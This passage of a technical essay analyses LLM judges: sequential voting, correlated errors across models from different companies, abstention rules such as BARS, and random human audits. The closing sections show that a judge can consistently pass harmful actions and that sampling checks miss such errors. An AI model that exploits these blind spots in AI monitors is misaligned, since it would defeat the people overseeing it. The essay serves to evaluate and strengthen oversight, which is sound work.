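Using another model is a more direct way to find errors that one model repeats. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out which model to query after each verdict when there are two possible answers. They assume the developer knows each model's price, average waiting time and accuracy on both kinds of case. Their method adds up the evidence from each verdict, much as the sequential probability ratio test does, and stops when the probability of error falls below a chosen limit.

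Suppose a lenient judge passes 90% of good items and fails 60% of bad ones, while a strict judge passes 60% of good items and fails 90% of bad ones. A "pass" from the strict judge multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while one from the lenient judge multiplies them by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If the evidence so far favours "good", the strict judge should vote next, because on good items it supplies about 36% more evidence per call on average, even though it makes more mistakes on them. If the evidence favours "bad", the lenient judge should vote next.

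Li and colleagues prove that switching between two models, one specialist for each answer, costs almost as little as the best possible policy as the permitted error rate approaches zero. This holds however many models are available. At an ordinary error rate, the best policy may still use every model.

The theorem assumes that models do not share errors, so it does not show that two models are enough to prevent them. Each model must be right more than half the time, whichever answer is correct, and once the correct answer is known, every new verdict must be independent of the earlier ones. Accuracy therefore cannot vary from item to item. Under these assumptions, even one model would find the correct answer to every question if the developer asked it often enough.

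Real judges do not meet these assumptions. If a judge were right 70% of the time on every item, and good and bad items were equally common, a verdict with a six-vote lead would be more than 99% likely to be correct. In the earlier beta-binomial example, votes were also right 70% of the time on average, but the most likely answer was wrong on 22.7% of questions. A rule that stopped at a lead of six would have a nominal error rate below 1% but would be wrong on more than a fifth of those questions.

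### Panels of different judges

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge voted once on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations, and in RewardBench, the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the one that 100 people chose most often.

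| | Effective votes | Panel majority correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The effective number of votes is calculated with the same formula as for repeated votes, using the correlation between different judges' errors. Judges from different companies shared almost as many errors as judges from the same company. The three strongest correlations on MNLI were each between judges from different companies, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

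Disagreement among the panel's judges still helped identify some doubtful verdicts. On MNLI, a single judge was wrong on 32% of items on average. The nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the rest. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the items. But Kohli calculates that a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

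Kohli also tried rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5. Each change left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason first reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges, so the test does not show what would happen if different prompts were mixed within one vote.

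More recent models also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options, and the average may also include questions that only one model missed, which would count as complete agreement. Even so, the figure suggests that the models often favoured the same wrong option.

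A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. That was better than choosing a model at random, since the average model scored 74.6%. Only four models scored higher than the vote, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a developer who knows which model is best and can use it alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer cannot tell from the votes which one.

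A second judge may be more useful as a check than as another voter. Suppose each of two judges settles on the wrong verdict for 10% of items, and the developer sends every disagreement to a person. The result depends on how many errors the judges share:

| Items on which both judges are wrong | Disagreements sent to a person | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 1.2% |
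| 5% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 8% | 4% | 8.3% |
| 10% (the same errors) | 0% | 10% |

A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean either that both judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### Declining to answer

A developer can also have the program return no verdict when the vote is divided, as Liu and colleagues did with BARS. As responses arrive, BARS computes the gap between the shares of the two leading answers and subtracts an allowance for chance. If the result is large enough, it waits for a run of identical answers and then returns the majority answer. If the gap remains unclear and BARS estimates that the remaining calls could not settle it, it declines to answer.

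They tested it on the same stored GSM8K and MATH responses as the other rules, with 80 problems from each set:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 65 | 40 |
| Accuracy on answered problems | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-vote majority on all problems | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Declined | 15 | 40 |
| Declined, although the majority was correct | 10 | 26 |
| Average responses used | 6.21 | 7.76 |

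On GSM8K, BARS used 22.3% fewer responses than a fixed vote of eight but left 18.8% of the problems unanswered. Simpler rules, such as ESC with a window of three, used even fewer responses and answered every problem. Any advantage of BARS over these rules must therefore come from its refusals to answer.

We can work out from these counts that the 16-vote majority was wrong on nine GSM8K problems and 21 MATH problems, and that BARS declined five of the nine and 14 of the 21. It therefore withheld nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, along with 36 correct ones. The majority was right on 26 of the 40 MATH problems that BARS declined, although Liu and colleagues describe these in their abstract as problems the model cannot solve. They also acknowledge that, with so few problems, the gain in accuracy on answered problems could be due to chance.

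Refusing to answer prevents errors when the votes are divided, but BARS still returned 11 wrong answers on problems where the votes looked settled. Liu and colleagues point out that their rule identifies a wrong mode with the same confidence as a correct one.

The same is true of a pass/fail judge. A developer who declines whenever the Beta rule reaches its cap of 16 would decline 61% of runs if the judge gives its more common verdict 60% of the time, but only 0.8% if it does so 90% of the time. These rates are the same whether the verdict is right or wrong, so declining would almost never stop a harmful action that the judge passes 90% of the time.

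Refusing to answer still helps somewhat, because the most common answer tends to have a smaller margin when it is wrong. In the beta-binomial example, declining every question on which the Beta rule reaches its cap would lower the error rate of returned verdicts from 24% for the full vote to 18%. But about three in five of the declined questions would have had a correct majority.

### Checking a random sample of early stops

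To find errors that the votes agree on, the developer needs answers from another source. For example, people can check a random sample of the early-stopped verdicts. This shows whether the judge's early-stopped verdicts are reliable enough to use, but it doesn't correct the ones that nobody checks.

Suppose 5% of early-stopped verdicts are wrong. The chance that n random checks find no error is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

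| Checks | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

If 59 checks find nothing wrong, the developer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%. Checking 59 verdicts out of 10,000 is nearly as informative as checking 59 out of 1,000, because the number of checks matters, not the share of verdicts they cover.

Finding an error in 59 checks does not show that the error rate is as high as 5%, because a rate of 1% would still produce at least one error 45% of the time. To tell these rates apart, the developer could check 181 verdicts and investigate if five or more are wrong. This would lead to an investigation 95% of the time if the error rate were 5%, but only about 4% of the time if it were 1%. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 460 checks.

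The people who check the judge also make mistakes. If 2% of their labels are wrong, 181 checks of a perfect judge would produce about 3.6 apparent errors on average, close to the five that trigger an investigation. A second person should therefore review each apparent error before the developer counts it.

Random checks of "pass" verdicts work poorly when harmful actions are rare. If 1% of actions are harmful and the judge passes all the harmful ones, only about 1% of its "pass" verdicts are wrong, and a developer would need to check 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error. The developer can instead collect actions already known to be harmful and run the judge and its stopping rule on those. If the judge passes 5% of such actions, testing 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, provided that they resemble the harmful actions that occur in use.
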